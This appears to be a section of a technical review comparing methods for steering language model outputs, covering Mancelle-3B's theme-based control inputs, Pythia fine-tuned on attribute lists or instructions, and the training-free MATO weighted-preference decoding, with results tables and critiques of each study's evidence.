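In 2026, Castillo and colleagues compared their model, Mancelle-3B, with baselines that included a SteerLM-style model. Mancelle-3B has a separate input for control signals. During pretraining, an encoder receives a list of themes that are present in or absent from the next stretch of text, and the part of the model that writes the text can read this list but not change it. The themes come from 844 groups of features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking down a network's internal activity, found in another language model.

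To find out how much of the control came from pretraining, Castillo and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary model, Pythia 2.8B, on the same 361,018 conversations that they used in Mancelle's fine-tuning. In these, GPT-4.1 mini had answered each question in a way that expressed an unrelated concept, such as connections in electrical circuits. One version of Pythia received a plain instruction that described the concept. The other received up to four themes as attributes, each with a level from 0 to 10:

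`Attributes: label:level, label:level, ...`

They tested both versions on 100 new concepts with ten questions each. GPT-5.6 Luna graded each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, whether it followed the question and whether it was fluent.

| Model and control signal | Concept | Relevance to question | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, instruction, no training on steering | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
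| Pythia, fine-tuned on attribute lists | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned on instructions | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Mancelle, themes matched to a description | 1.10 | 1.74 | 0.83 |
| Mancelle, themes derived from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |

Without steering, Pythia and Mancelle both scored a little under 0.3 for the concept. Fine-tuning on attribute lists therefore had a large effect, but plain instructions worked better.

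The two prompts contain different information, so this result doesn't mean that numbers are worse than words. The instruction describes the concept itself, while the list replaces it with the four closest of 844 themes, which may be only loosely related to it. Mancelle scored 1.10 when it received themes chosen in the same way, almost the same as the fine-tuned Pythia's 1.13. The information lost in the list probably explains much of the gap between 1.13 and 1.61. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions also had an advantage because they followed the same template in training and testing.

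### The levels were never varied

The experiment can't show how far a stated level controls the strength of an attribute, because Castillo and colleagues gave each concept one fixed set of levels. The training would also have made such control difficult to learn, because the levels describe how similar the theme is to the written description of the concept. An answer full of circuit imagery and an answer with a single mention of a circuit could therefore have the same level. In SteerLM, by contrast, the level describes how much of an attribute the response contains.

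Mancelle varied the strength of the signal from 0 to 6. With themes derived from examples, the concept score was 0.27 at strength 0, 0.37 at 3, 1.00 at 5 and 1.31 at 6. Nine tenths of the increase came between strengths 3 and 6. Because the score rises steadily in that range, a developer could relabel the scale to make the steps more even. On the current scale, a user who doubled the strength from 1 to 2 would notice almost no difference.

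Another test measured how well each form of control works when the prompt contains text that contradicts it. A language model wrote sentences to add to the user's question to try to remove the concept from the answer, and had up to eight attempts to improve them. On 50 concepts, the attribute list kept 73 per cent of its original concept score, the fine-tuned instruction 85 per cent and Mancelle 92 per cent. A low figure is a weakness if a developer sets the control and a user adds the text, but if the same user does both, following the later request may be right.

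### Weights in the prompt without fine-tuning

*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that state priorities between conflicting objectives, which Chang's and Castillo's prompts did not. Its baseline lists each preference with its weight and instructs an ordinary chat model to "attend to each principle proportionally to its weight". The baseline needs no training, so comparing against it should show any advantage of fine-tuning on weights.

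Luo and colleagues varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2 and plotted the average scores from two reward models. Prompting alone gave high scores, but the points were poorly distributed along the front. Rewards-in-Context and the two other trained methods gave smooth, well-spread fronts with generally lower scores. These results agree with Lee and colleagues' finding that an ordinary fine-tuned model barely responded to percentages in its prompt. Fine-tuning on scores seems to add control that instructions alone don't provide.

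However, the evidence is limited because the results appear only as a graph, with no measure of the gap between a weight and the resulting scores. The trained methods' lower scores are more surprising because the same reward models supplied their training scores and graded their output. Luo and colleagues suggest that a difference between training and test data caused the lower scores. Another possible cause is that Rewards-in-Context lost some of the original chat model's quality by imitating the older, simpler answers in its training set.

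A method can also produce a smooth front without delivering the requested quality. In one example, a user asks for a story about nuclear physics. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, the Rewards-in-Context output explained what holds an atomic nucleus together. With 0.7 on humour, the output was a few dull sentences about the Big Bang and a question about whether this was the kind of story the user wanted. Changing the weights altered the answer considerably and made it less helpful, but did not make it funny. Luo and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the weakness of competing methods, so it does not show how often this happens.

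Their own method, MATO, also works without training. It runs the model with a separate prompt for each preference and combines the next-token probabilities, using the weights as exponents. During generation, it shifts weight towards the preferences that the text satisfies least so far. It multiplies each starting weight by exp(−R/τ), where R is a running estimate of how well the text satisfies that preference and τ is 1, then rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if the user sets weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the running estimates reach 5 and 2, the weights for the next token become 0.17 and 0.83, reversing the user's priorities. This correction prevents one preference from dominating the other, but a stated weight no longer fixes how much influence a preference has at each point in the answer.

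In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues gave all preferences equal weight and varied their number. A language model graded how well each answer satisfied each preference, from 1 to 5. With the plain weighted prompt, the average fell from 4.31 for two preferences to 4.15 for four and 2.97 for ten. MATO's average fell from 4.33 to 3.15 over the same range. Some of the decline may be unavoidable, because ten randomly chosen preferences are more likely to conflict than two.
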